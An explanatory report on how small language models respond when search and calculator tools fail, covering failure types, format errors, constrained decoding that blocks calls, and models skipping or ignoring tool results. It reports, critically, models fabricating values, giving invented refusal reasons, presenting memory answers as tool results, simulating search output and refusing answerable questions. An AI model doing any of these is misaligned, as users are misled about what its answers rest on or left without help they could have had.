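# How small language models respond when search and calculator tools fail

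## What happens between a question, a tool call and an answer?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece, or token, at a time. Its only built-in source of facts is its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. The facts it can recall from them without outside help are its parametric knowledge, or memory, which stops growing when training ends. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are ordinary software, such as a web search or a calculator, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. A model that works through a task using tools is called an agent. Like other software, tools can fail. A search may find nothing, a server may time out, or a calculator may return an empty field, and the model still has to write something next. That text determines whether the user gets an answer and whether they learn that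 the tool failed.

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and serves one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, include models of up to about 12 billion parameters, and occasionally 20 billion. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, set the limit below 7 billion, so a 7-billion-parameter model counts as large. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters.

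People run such models as agents mainly for cost and control. According to the position paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) takes a few hours on a graphics processor, and a model on the user's own machine works offline and keeps the data there. The paper also argues that most agent work is narrow and repetitive, so much of what a large model can do goes unused. That argument is weakest when a tool fails, because the work is then no longer routine. Sharma and Mehta favour small models as the default but still reserve larger ones for knowledge-heavy questions that retrieval cannot settle, and a failed search can turn an easy question into one of these.

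### The loop, step by step

The question "What is 2% of Iceland's population?" requires a search for the population and then a calculation. All figures and traces for this example are illustrative.

The software around the model is the harness. It executes tool calls and determines what the model sees next. Before the model writes anything, the harness assembles its input: general instructions, a description of each tool (name, purpose, arguments) and the user's question. The model then writes a line of reasoning, "I need the population first", followed by a tool call:

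`search(query="population of Iceland")`

So far nothing has happened outside the model. The call is only text. The harness parses it, which means that it looks for the name of an available tool and for arguments of the right form, and if it finds them it runs the search. (If it does not, the result is a format error, which can arise before any tool runs.) The search returns a payload, the data that the model will get to see:

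`{"status": "ok", "results": ["Iceland has about 390,000 inhabitants."]}`

The harness copies the call and the payload into the transcript, the running record of the task, and sends all of it back to the model. The population is now in the model's input, so the model can write a second call, `calculator(expression="0.02 * 390000")`. The harness runs that too and appends the payload, `{"status": "ok", "result": 7800}`. On the third pass the model writes a sentence with no call in it, "2% of Iceland's population is about 7,800 people", and the harness sends it to the user.

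Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the bookkeeping as one equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

C(t) is everything the model receives at step t, a(t) is the action it writes, o(t) is what comes back, and ⊕ means "append to the transcript". In the example, C(1) holds the instructions and the question, C(2) adds the search call and its payload, and C(3) adds the calculation. At each step the model draws its next action from a probability distribution conditioned on C(t). The harness normally appends every action word for word, even if it failed, so a failed call and its error message become part of the text the model continues from.

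This pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought, in their definition, only adds to the context for later steps; it doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. Their question-answering agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. According to Gumaan, essentially every agent framework since has kept the pattern, including those for small models. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with PaLM-540B, a model of 540 billion parameters, so the loop now used with small models was designed around a very large one.

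Srivastava and colleagues list three constraints of small models: short context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), weaker instruction following and shallower reasoning. For models below 1 billion parameters, their framework allows 512 tokens of prompt and 1,024 of context. If every call and result stays in the transcript, a few failed calls with long error messages would use up much of that context.

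The figure 390,000 can also come from the model's training text, which mentions Iceland's population many times, so a model may be able to give a fair estimate without searching. A memory answer is one that comes from training even though a tool was available or the model had called one. It can have the same wording as an answer based on a tool's payload, so only the transcript shows whether a payload supports it.

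### Two ways to sort failures

Tool failures differ in whether the tool reports them and in how long they last. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separates signalled failures, where the response indicates that the call failed, from unsignalled ones, where the status is "ok" but the payload is empty, corrupted, cut short or otherwise unusable. A transient failure may clear if the model tries again, but a persistent one will not. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions into four categories, using "explicit" for signalled, "implicit" for unsignalled and "permanent" for persistent. The error messages in the table below come from that paper's list, and the other cases are invented for the Iceland example.

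| Failure | Search | Calculator | Fitting next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled, transient | "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | "504 Gateway Timeout", from a calculator on a remote server | Repeat the call, within a limit |
| Signalled, persistent | "402 Account Quota Exhausted" | "410 Tool Permanently Removed" | Take another route, or stop and report |
| Unsignalled, transient | Status "ok" with an empty list while the index reloads; the same query works a minute later | Status "ok" with no value, then 7,800 on the next try | Check the payload, then repeat the call |
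| Unsignalled, persistent | Status "ok" with a page about the Iceland supermarket chain, every time | Status "ok" with 780,000, every time, because the software reads "2%" as 2 | Check the payload, then change the call, take another route, or stop and report |

A model can see a failure signal in the transcript, but it usually can't tell how long the failure will last. Zhu and colleagues class the message "500 Internal Server Error" as transient, and in their benchmark a transient fault affects only the first call. Sethi and colleagues also use a 500 error, but their test returns the same payload on every call, so no retry can succeed. A model seeing the message for the first time can only tell these situations apart by trying again, so one retry is reasonable but a long series is not. A message such as "410 Tool Permanently Removed" shows that the failure is permanent, so no retry is needed.

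When a tool fails without signalling an error, the model has to check the result even though nothing in the payload prompts it to. Some of these failures are easy to catch. For example, 780,000 cannot be 2% of a population that the transcript gives as 390,000. But if the search had returned 930,000 inhabitants with status "ok", the calculator would have produced a consistent 18,600, and only the model's own knowledge of Iceland could have exposed the error. Memory is sometimes the only available check on a tool's result, even though it is a doubtful substitute for one.

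An empty search result is the hardest case to classify. It may mean the search broke down, the query was poor, or the search worked and there is nothing to find. Sethi and colleagues count it as unsignalled when the status is "ok", even if the response includes a message that the query ran and returned no rows. Their criterion is sensible for a user who wants a value, because the payload doesn't contain one, whatever the reason.

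### Eight responses to one empty search

Suppose the search for "population of Iceland" returns `{"status": "ok", "results": []}`. The model could now write any of the following.

| Response | What the model writes | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed query | `search(query="Iceland number of inhabitants")` | Yes, while it serves the same question and the number of attempts has a limit |
| Identical retry | `search(query="population of Iceland")` | Only if the failure may be transient, and then once or twice |
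| Honest report | "The search returned no results, so I can't give you the figure." | Yes, once the reasonable alternatives have run out |
| Unhelpful refusal | "Sorry, I can't answer that question." | No, because another query or a labelled estimate would have served the user |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not permitted to share population data." | No, because the reason is invented |
| Labelled memory answer | "My search found nothing. From memory, Iceland has about 390,000 people, so 2% is roughly 7,800." | Yes, if an estimate is useful and the instructions allow it |
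| Unlabelled memory answer | "2% of Iceland's population is about 7,800 people." | No, even when the figure is right |
| Fabrication | "Iceland has 512,340 inhabitants, so 2% is 10,247." | Never |

Sethi and colleagues use a shorter list of responses: an honest report, an unfaithful refusal, a fabrication or a hedged answer, which gives a value with a warning. Their questions concern fictional records in private systems, such as the balance of a particular bank account. Such a balance cannot be in a model's training data, so any figure that isn't in the payload is invented. Iceland's population is public, so a model that doesn't report a failed search may still give a correct figure from its training. In this report, fabrication means stating as fact a value that neither the payload nor real knowledge supports. Writing "The search gives 390,000" after an empty result is a mixed case, because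 it gives a sound value but falsely attributes it to the search.

Whether an agent may fall back on memory depends partly on who deploys it. The standard prompt of Zhu and colleagues contains the rule "Never substitute a tool result with internal knowledge", which even a carefully labelled estimate would break. That rule suits a workflow that books flights or moves money. It is less suited to a casual question about Iceland's population, because the population changes slowly and a rough figure may be all the user wants. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, let one version of their agent fall back on memory. If it had not answered a multi-step question within seven steps, it sampled 21 chains of reasoning from the model's own knowledge and took the majority answer. This line of work has included the fallback from the start, though the rule as they state it doesn't include a label telling the reader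 that the answer came from memory.

Yao and colleagues classified one of their published traces as a false positive, meaning a right answer that rests on a wrong fact. The model was asked which of two board games, *San Marco* or *About Time*, came out first. Its search for *About Time* returned no page and no similar titles. The model then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came first. The answer matched the benchmark's key, but the model had dated a film instead of a game. A user who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

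In one of the hand-written examples in their prompts, the search for "Adam Clayton Powell" also fails, but the tool lists similar titles, and the next action is a search for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)". The comparison is only suggestive, since a person wrote one trace and a model wrote the other. Still, it is much easier to write a changed query from a list of suggestions than from an empty list. The harness can also restrict what the model does next. Sethi and colleagues force a tool call on the first turn, allow calls on the next two and prohibit them after that, so a model in their test cannot keep retrying instead of answering.

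A judge needs the whole transcript, not just the last line, to assess a refusal. To decide whether a model's stated reason is faithful, Sethi and colleagues compare it with the tool's declared capabilities and the payload it returned. "I have no way to look up population figures" is false if the model has a working search tool, but may be true if it has only a calculator. A reason can also be true without justifying the refusal. "The search found nothing, so I can't say" is true after one empty result, but the model could still have tried an obvious second query. The same answer is right if several different queries have failed and the instructions forbid answering from memory.

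Because the example uses two tools, the calculator can also make an invented figure look supported. If the model invents the figure 512,340 and sends `0.02 * 512340` to the calculator, the calculator correctly returns 10,246.8 with status "ok". The transcript then contains a genuine, successful payload computed from a number that no source supplied. A model can recover more easily from a calculator failure. If it has the population, it can do the multiplication itself and say so, and a reader who sees the 390,000 can check the result.

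## Why do small models' tool calls fail on format?

The harness runs a call only if the model writes it in the expected format. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) points out that a model must get that format right while also interpreting the question, choosing a tool and composing a reply. Small models follow instructions less reliably than larger ones, so the format requirement probably hurts their performance more.

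Suppose the harness for the Iceland question reads calls only in the form `search(query="...")`, and its calculator accepts only digits, decimal points and arithmetic signs.

| What goes wrong | The call | What comes back | Can the model read an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser doesn't recognise the call | `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "population of Iceland"}}` | Nothing | No |
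| The syntax is valid but a name is wrong | `search(q="population of Iceland")` | "search() got an unexpected keyword argument 'q'" | Yes |
| An argument has the wrong form | `calculator(expression="2% of 390,000")` | "Invalid expression" | Yes, if the calculator checks its input |
| The call is correct but the output is malformed | `search(query="population of Iceland")` | `{"status": "ok", "results": ["Iceland has about 39` | No, unless the harness checks the payload |

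The JSON call in the top row would work in many other systems. Here the parser doesn't recognize it as a call, so the harness treats the text as the final answer and ends the task. The user sees a line of code, and no message is sent back to the model that could prompt a correction.

A wrong name in a tool call usually produces an error message, but a model can use that message to repair one call and still repeat the mistake with the next tool. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Qwen2.5-7B after training with a method called ToolRL. The model had to compare the first names of two people, one of them known only as somebody's sibling. It called a family-relationship tool with an invented field, `output_format`, and dropped the field after reading the error. It then asked for the relationship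 "parent", and the tool replied with the eight values it accepts. The model concluded that "child" and "parent" were both not working, although "child" was valid and the tool had found no record. It then added `output_format` again when it called a second tool. Three of its five calls failed on format, and it told the user that it couldn't find the names. The paper uses this trace as a contrast to its own method, so the trace doesn't show how common the pattern is.

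Models rarely overlook error messages about rejected calls. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools fail on purpose, a method called fault injection. One fault rejected a call as if a parameter had been renamed. Six hosted models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families treated this error as a problem in 91.2% of 284 trials.

An argument in the wrong form is more dangerous when the tool accepts it instead of returning an error. In Python, the percent sign gives the remainder after a division. A calculator that passes its input straight to Python would therefore evaluate `2 % 390000` as 2 and return it with status "ok", which turns the format error into an unsignalled failure.

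In the bottom row, the tool is at fault, and the failure is unsignalled because the status is still "ok". A harness that checks the payload can replace it with an error message. If the harness copies the payload unchanged, the model has to detect that "39" is the start of a longer number.

### When a lost call counts as a decision not to use the tool

If a benchmark counts only executed calls, a model whose call the parser missed looks the same as a model that never tried to use the tool. In Kraishan's study, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters, wrote tool-call syntax into its message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and none of those calls ran. Kraishan treats this as a property of that model in that interface, and as a limitation of his comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones.

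The same ambiguity affects Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of which 750 require a tool. Its "Tool-Skip" label covers every response to those 750 that lacks a valid executed call. A memory answer and a lost call therefore get the same label. Soni ran 22 models and kept three off the leaderboard:

- glm-4-9b, with 9 billion parameters, made no clean executed call on the questions that required one. The trace shows this directly.
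- mistral-7b, with 7 billion, had the same result, but Soni thinks the parser may have contributed.
- deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b, with 8 billion, produced invalid raw text. Soni attributes this to a mismatch in the chat template, which lays out a conversation as model input, or in the software that turns tokens back into text.

Some answers from the two models without calls still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values, so someone reading only the answer would have assumed the tool had run.

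All three models excluded from the leaderboard are small. They make up half of the six runs, out of 22, whose names state a size below 10 billion parameters. Excluding them was right for a fair comparison, but it means that among small models, the leaderboard covers only those whose tool calls were in a usable format. Someone who installs a small model with default settings may get worse results than the leaderboard shows.

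A larger sample suggests that calls are often lost to formatting errors. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) gave 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of up to 27 billion parameters access to dictionaries and grammatical analysers. Fourteen never made a call, and 11 of those couldn't produce one that a parser could read. At most three declined to use the tools, though a simple count would have put all 14 in that group. Half of the other models' calls named a language the toolkit doesn't support, which is an argument error.

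Looking everything up in advance and writing the results into the prompt removes the need for a tool call. A linguist judged 272 translations into English by Qwen3.8-27B under each condition, and accepted 13 without help, 43 with the lookups in the prompt and 55 with the tools attached. Putting the lookups in the prompt therefore added 30 accepted translations, compared with 42 for the tools. But Qwen3.8-27B was also the only model that called the tools on nearly every sentence and still answered in prose, so these figures don't show how much a small model would gain.

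Parsers cause some of these failures because model families mark their tool calls differently. Serving software for open-weight models, such as vLLM or SGLang, uses a parser to convert each family's notation into a common structure, and the operator may have to select the right one. With the wrong parser, a correct call can reach the harness as ordinary text. Gumaan had a similar but smaller problem. His prompt demonstrated the call format as a dialogue, and the models copied its "you:" label into their replies, which the parser then rejected. They did this more often in some of the harnesses he was comparing than in others, which distorted the comparison, and he lost a full run. His parser now strips such labels first.

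Reading the raw text before parsing it distinguishes several of these cases. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts wrong responses into empty outputs, text without a parseable call, and calls with a wrong name or parameter. Small Qwen2.5 models often return empty outputs when the system prompt is long, often because they reach the token limit. The benchmark tries several parsers before classifying a response as text without a call. The responses left in this category are typically sentences such as "I cannot help with this request", which are much better evidence that the model chose not to call a tool than a missing call alone.

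A benchmark can also overrate a model's tool calling. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two Spanish-language security models with the same architecture and tokenizer, one with 662 million parameters and the other with 1.1 billion. A benchmark that searched the output for keywords scored them 0.660 and 0.650. Santillana then gave both models prompts from their own tool-training data and required a well-formed call with a plausible argument that wasn't copied from the training answer. The smaller model passed all six prompts. The larger model, whose benchmark score came from mentioning tools in prose, failed every time at every checkpoint he tested.

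### A required answer format can block the call

Sometimes the serving software makes a tool call impossible by enforcing the format meant for the final answer. Developers often want that answer as JSON with fixed fields so that another program can process it. They describe the fields in a JSON schema, which the software enforces by constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would violate the schema to zero.

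Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that an agent for trade inquiries stopped searching when they switched on such a schema. They tested six open-weight models:

- GPT-OSS-20B
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B
- Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters)
- Qwen3.5-122B-A10B
- Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking
- Qwen3.5-397B-A17B

In the main test, each model had to analyse an order for LED strip lights, with instructions to look up the buyer on the web and the product standards in a database. Each model ran five times per condition. The open-weight models all called a tool in every run when tools were enabled without a schema, but never when both were enabled. The proprietary GPT-5.4-mini called tools in every run under both conditions.

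Of the fixes tested, only separating the two steps restored the tool calls. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made no calls on more than 200 further queries about other companies and markets. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than 20. An API setting that requires a tool call didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples.

Li and colleagues traced the failure through SGLang. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that begins with "<". Because the schema permitted only JSON, SGLang blocked that character in every decoding state they inspected. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but SGLang overrides them afterwards, so training could not have restored the call.

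Li and colleagues also hypothesize that models may prioritize the schema over the action. The token mask is enough to explain the zeros, though, and while it is active nobody can observe whether the model would otherwise have called a tool. GPT-5.4-mini may differ because its provider enforces schemas in another way, but the researchers couldn't check that from outside.

The blocked models still had to fill in the fields. GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B tended to write content that imitated a search, in one case the words "Simulated Web Search Results". Some outputs set the field `need_search` to true, but no search took place. A user who received one of the invented results would probably blame the model, although a server setting had removed its only way to get real data.

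The remedy is to run the tools first and format the answer afterwards. For the Iceland question, the harness would leave the schema off while the model searches and calculates. It would then disable the tools, turn on the schema and prompt the model to turn the collected results into something like `{"answer": 7800}`. In the production agent, this two-pass method raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%. All answers remained valid JSON, and the agent made five to eight calls per session. The method requires an extra round of generation and more tokens, since the second pass has to process the collected results.

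Five runs of one prompt is weak evidence for a general claim about models, but the small sample matters less here because a mask that excludes a token does so every time. The more important limitation is that the paper doesn't test a small model. Its smallest has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. A small model on the same software should also fail to produce tool calls, since the mask works outside the model.

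Constrained decoding can also help if the schema describes the call itself. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted the output to a valid tool name and a set of arguments. On RoTBench, a test of tool use, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% by removing format errors. More than half of the model's apparent errors in choosing a tool therefore seem to have been format errors.

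### Training and unfamiliar tools

When nothing blocks the call, a model's training largely determines whether it writes a valid one. At the point where a tool call should begin, Santillana's 1.1-billion-parameter model assigned the opening marker a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, even after a dedicated phase of about 6 billion tokens of tool training. His smaller model was trained on very few instruction examples, but about 65% of its training text was code and technical material, which is full of brackets and named fields. Saved checkpoints show that early in training the larger model had a tendency to open calls, which it lost during a phase dominated by web text. The two models also differ in size and training length, so Santillana calls the comparison a natural experiment and doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

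About 3.3 hours of further training on one GPU fixed most of the formatting errors. The share of well-formed calls rose from 10.0% to 95.9% on 269 examples from the training data. The repaired model passed 53.6% of 238 new prompts, while its sibling passed 42.8%. Both models now call tools too readily. When a prompt mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but needed no tool, the repaired model answered without a call only 17% of the time, and the sibling did so 9% of the time.

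Larger models can also get an unfamiliar format wrong. In *Better Models* (July 2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher described a problem with the edit tool of Pi, a coding agent. The tool takes a list of replacements, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's newer models, sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Anthropic models didn't do this. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the replacement text was correct.

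He never triggered the error with a single fresh request, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript halved that rate. A strict mode, which appears to constrain the call to the schema, eliminated the failures in his runs.

Ronacher suspects that the failures occur because Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code, its own coding agent, or in something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flatter set of fields, and its software accepts alternative field names and silently discards unknown ones. A model trained there could add a stray field and still earn its reward, while becoming more likely to use that tool's layout. Ronacher can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and his failure rate comes from a single session.

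If he is right, developers could reduce format errors by giving a tool the field names and layout that a model already tends to use. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* tests a related idea by adapting tool descriptions to each small model. Qwen2.5-3B identified the right parameters in 26.7% of single-turn cases with both adapted descriptions and constrained decoding, up from 16.2%.

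## Do small models answer from memory even when the tool works?

Models don't always call a tool when they can write a valid call, or use a good result when they get one. How often this happens while the tools work is the baseline for judging what models do after a failure. If a model answers a third of its questions from memory while the search tool works, then answering from memory after a failed search may have nothing to do with the failure.

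In the Iceland example, the model skips the tool if it writes "about 7,800 people" without searching. It ignores the result if it searches, receives a population of 390,000, and then calculates 7,000 using an outdated figure from its training, such as 350,000. A harness can detect a skipped tool by counting calls, but it has to compare the answer with the search result to detect an ignored result.

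### Small models search less, although they know less

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models search less than large ones, even though they have less knowledge stored in their weights and so more reason to search. The researchers gave Qwen3 models of five sizes a Wikipedia search tool and multi-hop questions, in which one lookup supplies what the next one needs. The table gives F1 scores on four sets of these questions. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The search counts are for HotpotQA, and the paper reports them for three of the five sizes.

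| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 19.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 50.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 53.4 | 54.7 | 69.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.84 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (larger) | 3.02 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 32.5 |

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.72 searches per question, a little over half as many as Qwen3-32B. That is low for questions that usually take at least two lookups. Answering from memory also went against the prompt, which instructed every model to look up the information it needed.

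One question was which country the director of *The Great Silence* was born in. Qwen3-1.7B wrote that it needed to search, but made no call. From memory, it named the wrong director, Sergio Leone, then the right one, Sergio Corbucci, and wrote that his name sounded Spanish. Qwen3-32B searched twice and answered Italy. But format errors account for some of the missing searches. Liu and colleagues found both invented answers and calls with faulty syntax in the small models' outputs, but don't report how many there were of each.

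Missing information seems to limit Qwen3-1.7B more than weak reasoning does. Its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7% when it received the evidence that the 32B model had found. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the test included only questions that the 32B model had answered correctly.

A small model could skip some searches by answering from memory only when it is very likely to be right. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a classifier that estimates that likelihood from a model's internal activity, and had models answer the highest-rated queries without searching. With 10% of queries answered this way, Qwen3-32B lost 0.6 points on HotpotQA, while two versions of Qwen3-1.7B lost about 15. Even at 5%, the small versions lost 4.8 and 9.0 points. The researchers conclude that small models should always search. However, both small versions, unlike the 32B model, had been trained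 to search for everything, which may have made them worse at answering from memory.

Liu and colleagues also examined 66 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly but a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on the larger model's transcripts got wrong. They found hallucination in 33 cases and too little or poor retrieval in 23, including 16 cases that had both problems. Their hallucination category covers both false recall and distrust of retrieved information, so it doesn't distinguish skipping a search from ignoring its results.

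### Skipping and ignoring in ToolFailBench

Soni designed ToolFailBench to tell these failures apart. The benchmark covers finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with 150 questions in each field that require a tool and 50 control questions that don't. A control question asks for an explanation, such as how dollar-cost averaging works.

For each question that requires a tool, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorized. For example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 where the training data would suggest about $180. A model that answers $247.83 has used the tool's result, while an answer near $180 suggests that it relied on memory. Soni doesn't claim to know where a wrong value comes from, since a model could also have made it up. The model may call a tool in its first turn and must answer in the next, so it can't retry.

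A rule-based program and two large language models label each response, and the majority decides.

| Label | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Questions that require a tool | The model made no valid call that the harness executed |
| Result-Ignore | Questions that require a tool | The model called the tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the returned data |
| Output-Fabrication | Questions that require a tool | The answer adds invented details, such as dates or identifiers, to the returned data |
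| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control questions | The model called a tool |

The next table compares the three small models on the 19-model leaderboard with three larger ones. "Clean use" means the model called the right tool and reported its result faithfully. The first four columns of figures add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Called a tool on control questions |
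|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (larger) | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (larger) | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Grok-4.3 (hosted) | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score, and the small models came 16th, 17th and last. In 18 of the 19 models, skipping the tool was more common than ignoring its result. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result in about 38% of the cases in which it had called the tool, compared with about 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because Qwen2.5-7B nearly always reports the result when it calls a tool, a developer could improve its results by forcing a call, but that would do much less for Llama-3.1-8B.

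Llama-3.1-8B was labelled as skipping the tool on 20.6% of the questions that required one, which is odd because it called a tool on 98.4% of the control questions. Both language-model judges also assign Tool-Skip when the model calls a tool other than the expected one, and each field has nine tools to choose from. Some of the 20.6% may therefore be wrong tool choices rather than answers from memory.

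The Result-Ignore label is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes empty or generic answers. The three raters agreed less on it than on Tool-Skip, with a kappa of 0.53 against 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Even so, labelling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 30.4% and 5.1%.

How often models ignore results also depends on the field. Among the 17 models other than the two Llamas, the median rate by the rule-based labels was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models associate well-known companies with particular prices and ratios, and that these associations compete with the tool's result. He presents this as one possible explanation, because some traps may be more tempting than others.

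### Is it always wrong to ignore an implausible result?

In ToolFailBench, a model that answers from memory instead of reporting the tool's value is violating its instructions. The prompt describes the tool's return as "ground truth" and requires the model to report the value even if it contradicts what the model remembers. If a value looks unusual, the model should report it first and may then add that it seems off.

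This rule makes sense for share prices. A remembered price is months or years old, so a working tool would often return a surprising figure. But the rule fails for the calculator that returns 780,000 as 2% of 390,000, because the model would have to report a plainly wrong figure.

A search result that gives Iceland's population as 930,000 is harder to judge, because the only evidence against it is the model's own memory. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B performed worse when it answered only the queries it was most confident about from memory, which is a reason for small models in particular not to overrule a search result from memory.

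A model that doubts a value could write, "The search gives 930,000, which is far more than the 390,000 or so I would expect," instead of silently replacing the value. The user would then have both numbers, and the answer would still comply with Soni's prompt. A model that copied every payload would have a Result-Ignore rate of zero, but it would also pass on 780,000 without comment, so a low rate isn't evidence that a model checks what its tools return.

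### The gap between needing a tool and calling it

Soni decides in advance which questions require a tool. That works for invented values, which no model could have learned. For sums and general knowledge, the need for a tool depends on the model, since one model may always get a multiplication right that another gets wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define need by what each model can do alone. The model answers each question ten times without tools, and if any answer is wrong, it counts as needing the tool for that question. The researchers then make the tool available and record whether the model calls it.

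The paper tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. A mismatch is a tool call that the model needed but didn't make, or made but didn't need. The table gives the paper's mismatch rates, along with the share of questions on which each model called the tool, calculated from the paper's counts.

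| Model | Tool | Mismatch | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Calculator | 41.7% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Calculator | 26.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calculator | 38.5% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Calculator | 54.0% | 25% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | Search | 31.1% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Search | 41.8% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search | 30.8% | 43% | 21% |
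| Llama-3.2-3B | Search | 32.8% | 26% | 17% |

Every model skipped more than half of the tool calls it needed, except Qwen3-8B with the calculator. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often for problems it could solve alone than for those it couldn't. The same model can also overuse one tool and underuse another. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 45% of the problems it could solve without it, but searched for only 32% of the factual questions it needed help with.

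The definition of need is strict. With five runs instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as requiring the calculator falls from 32.0% to 26.2%. The study also measures whether a model called the tool, but not whether the call improved the answer. A search may not help on TruthfulQA, because its questions draw on popular falsehoods that a web search can also return.

A model might make these mistakes because it has no information about its own limits, or because it has the information and doesn't act on it. Cheng and colleagues looked inside the models to find out which. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from these numbers. The researchers fitted one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict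 whether it would call it. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states: w(c) points from "not needed" to "needed", and w(a) from "no call" to "call". The cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree:

cos(w(c), w(a)) = w(c) · w(a) / (‖w(c)‖ ‖w(a)‖)

It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. At 0, a shift towards "needed" does not move the hidden state towards "call".

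Both properties were often readable, although need was harder to read for factual questions than for arithmetic. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly agreed in the middle layers on arithmetic. They were nearly perpendicular at the last token of the prompt, in the late layers that determine what the model writes next. When the researchers traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that in most of the errors the probe identified the need correctly but the model did the opposite, often when the probe's output was close to certain. They call this the knowing-doing gap. The directions were also nearly perpendicular in Llama-3.1-70B, with similarities of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

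"Knowing" may be too strong a word. A long sum looks harder than a short one, so the probe may be detecting the length of the expression rather than any estimate of the model's own ability. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why need is easier to detect in arithmetic, and they call their evidence about need correlational. They have stronger evidence about the tool call itself, because shifting the hidden states along w(a) reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

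The information about need is good enough to help decide when to call a tool. When the need probe forced or blocked the call on questions it had not seen before, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. Asking the model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for the probe. When the prompt required Llama-3.1-8B to first answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, it answered "no" for all 817 factual questions.

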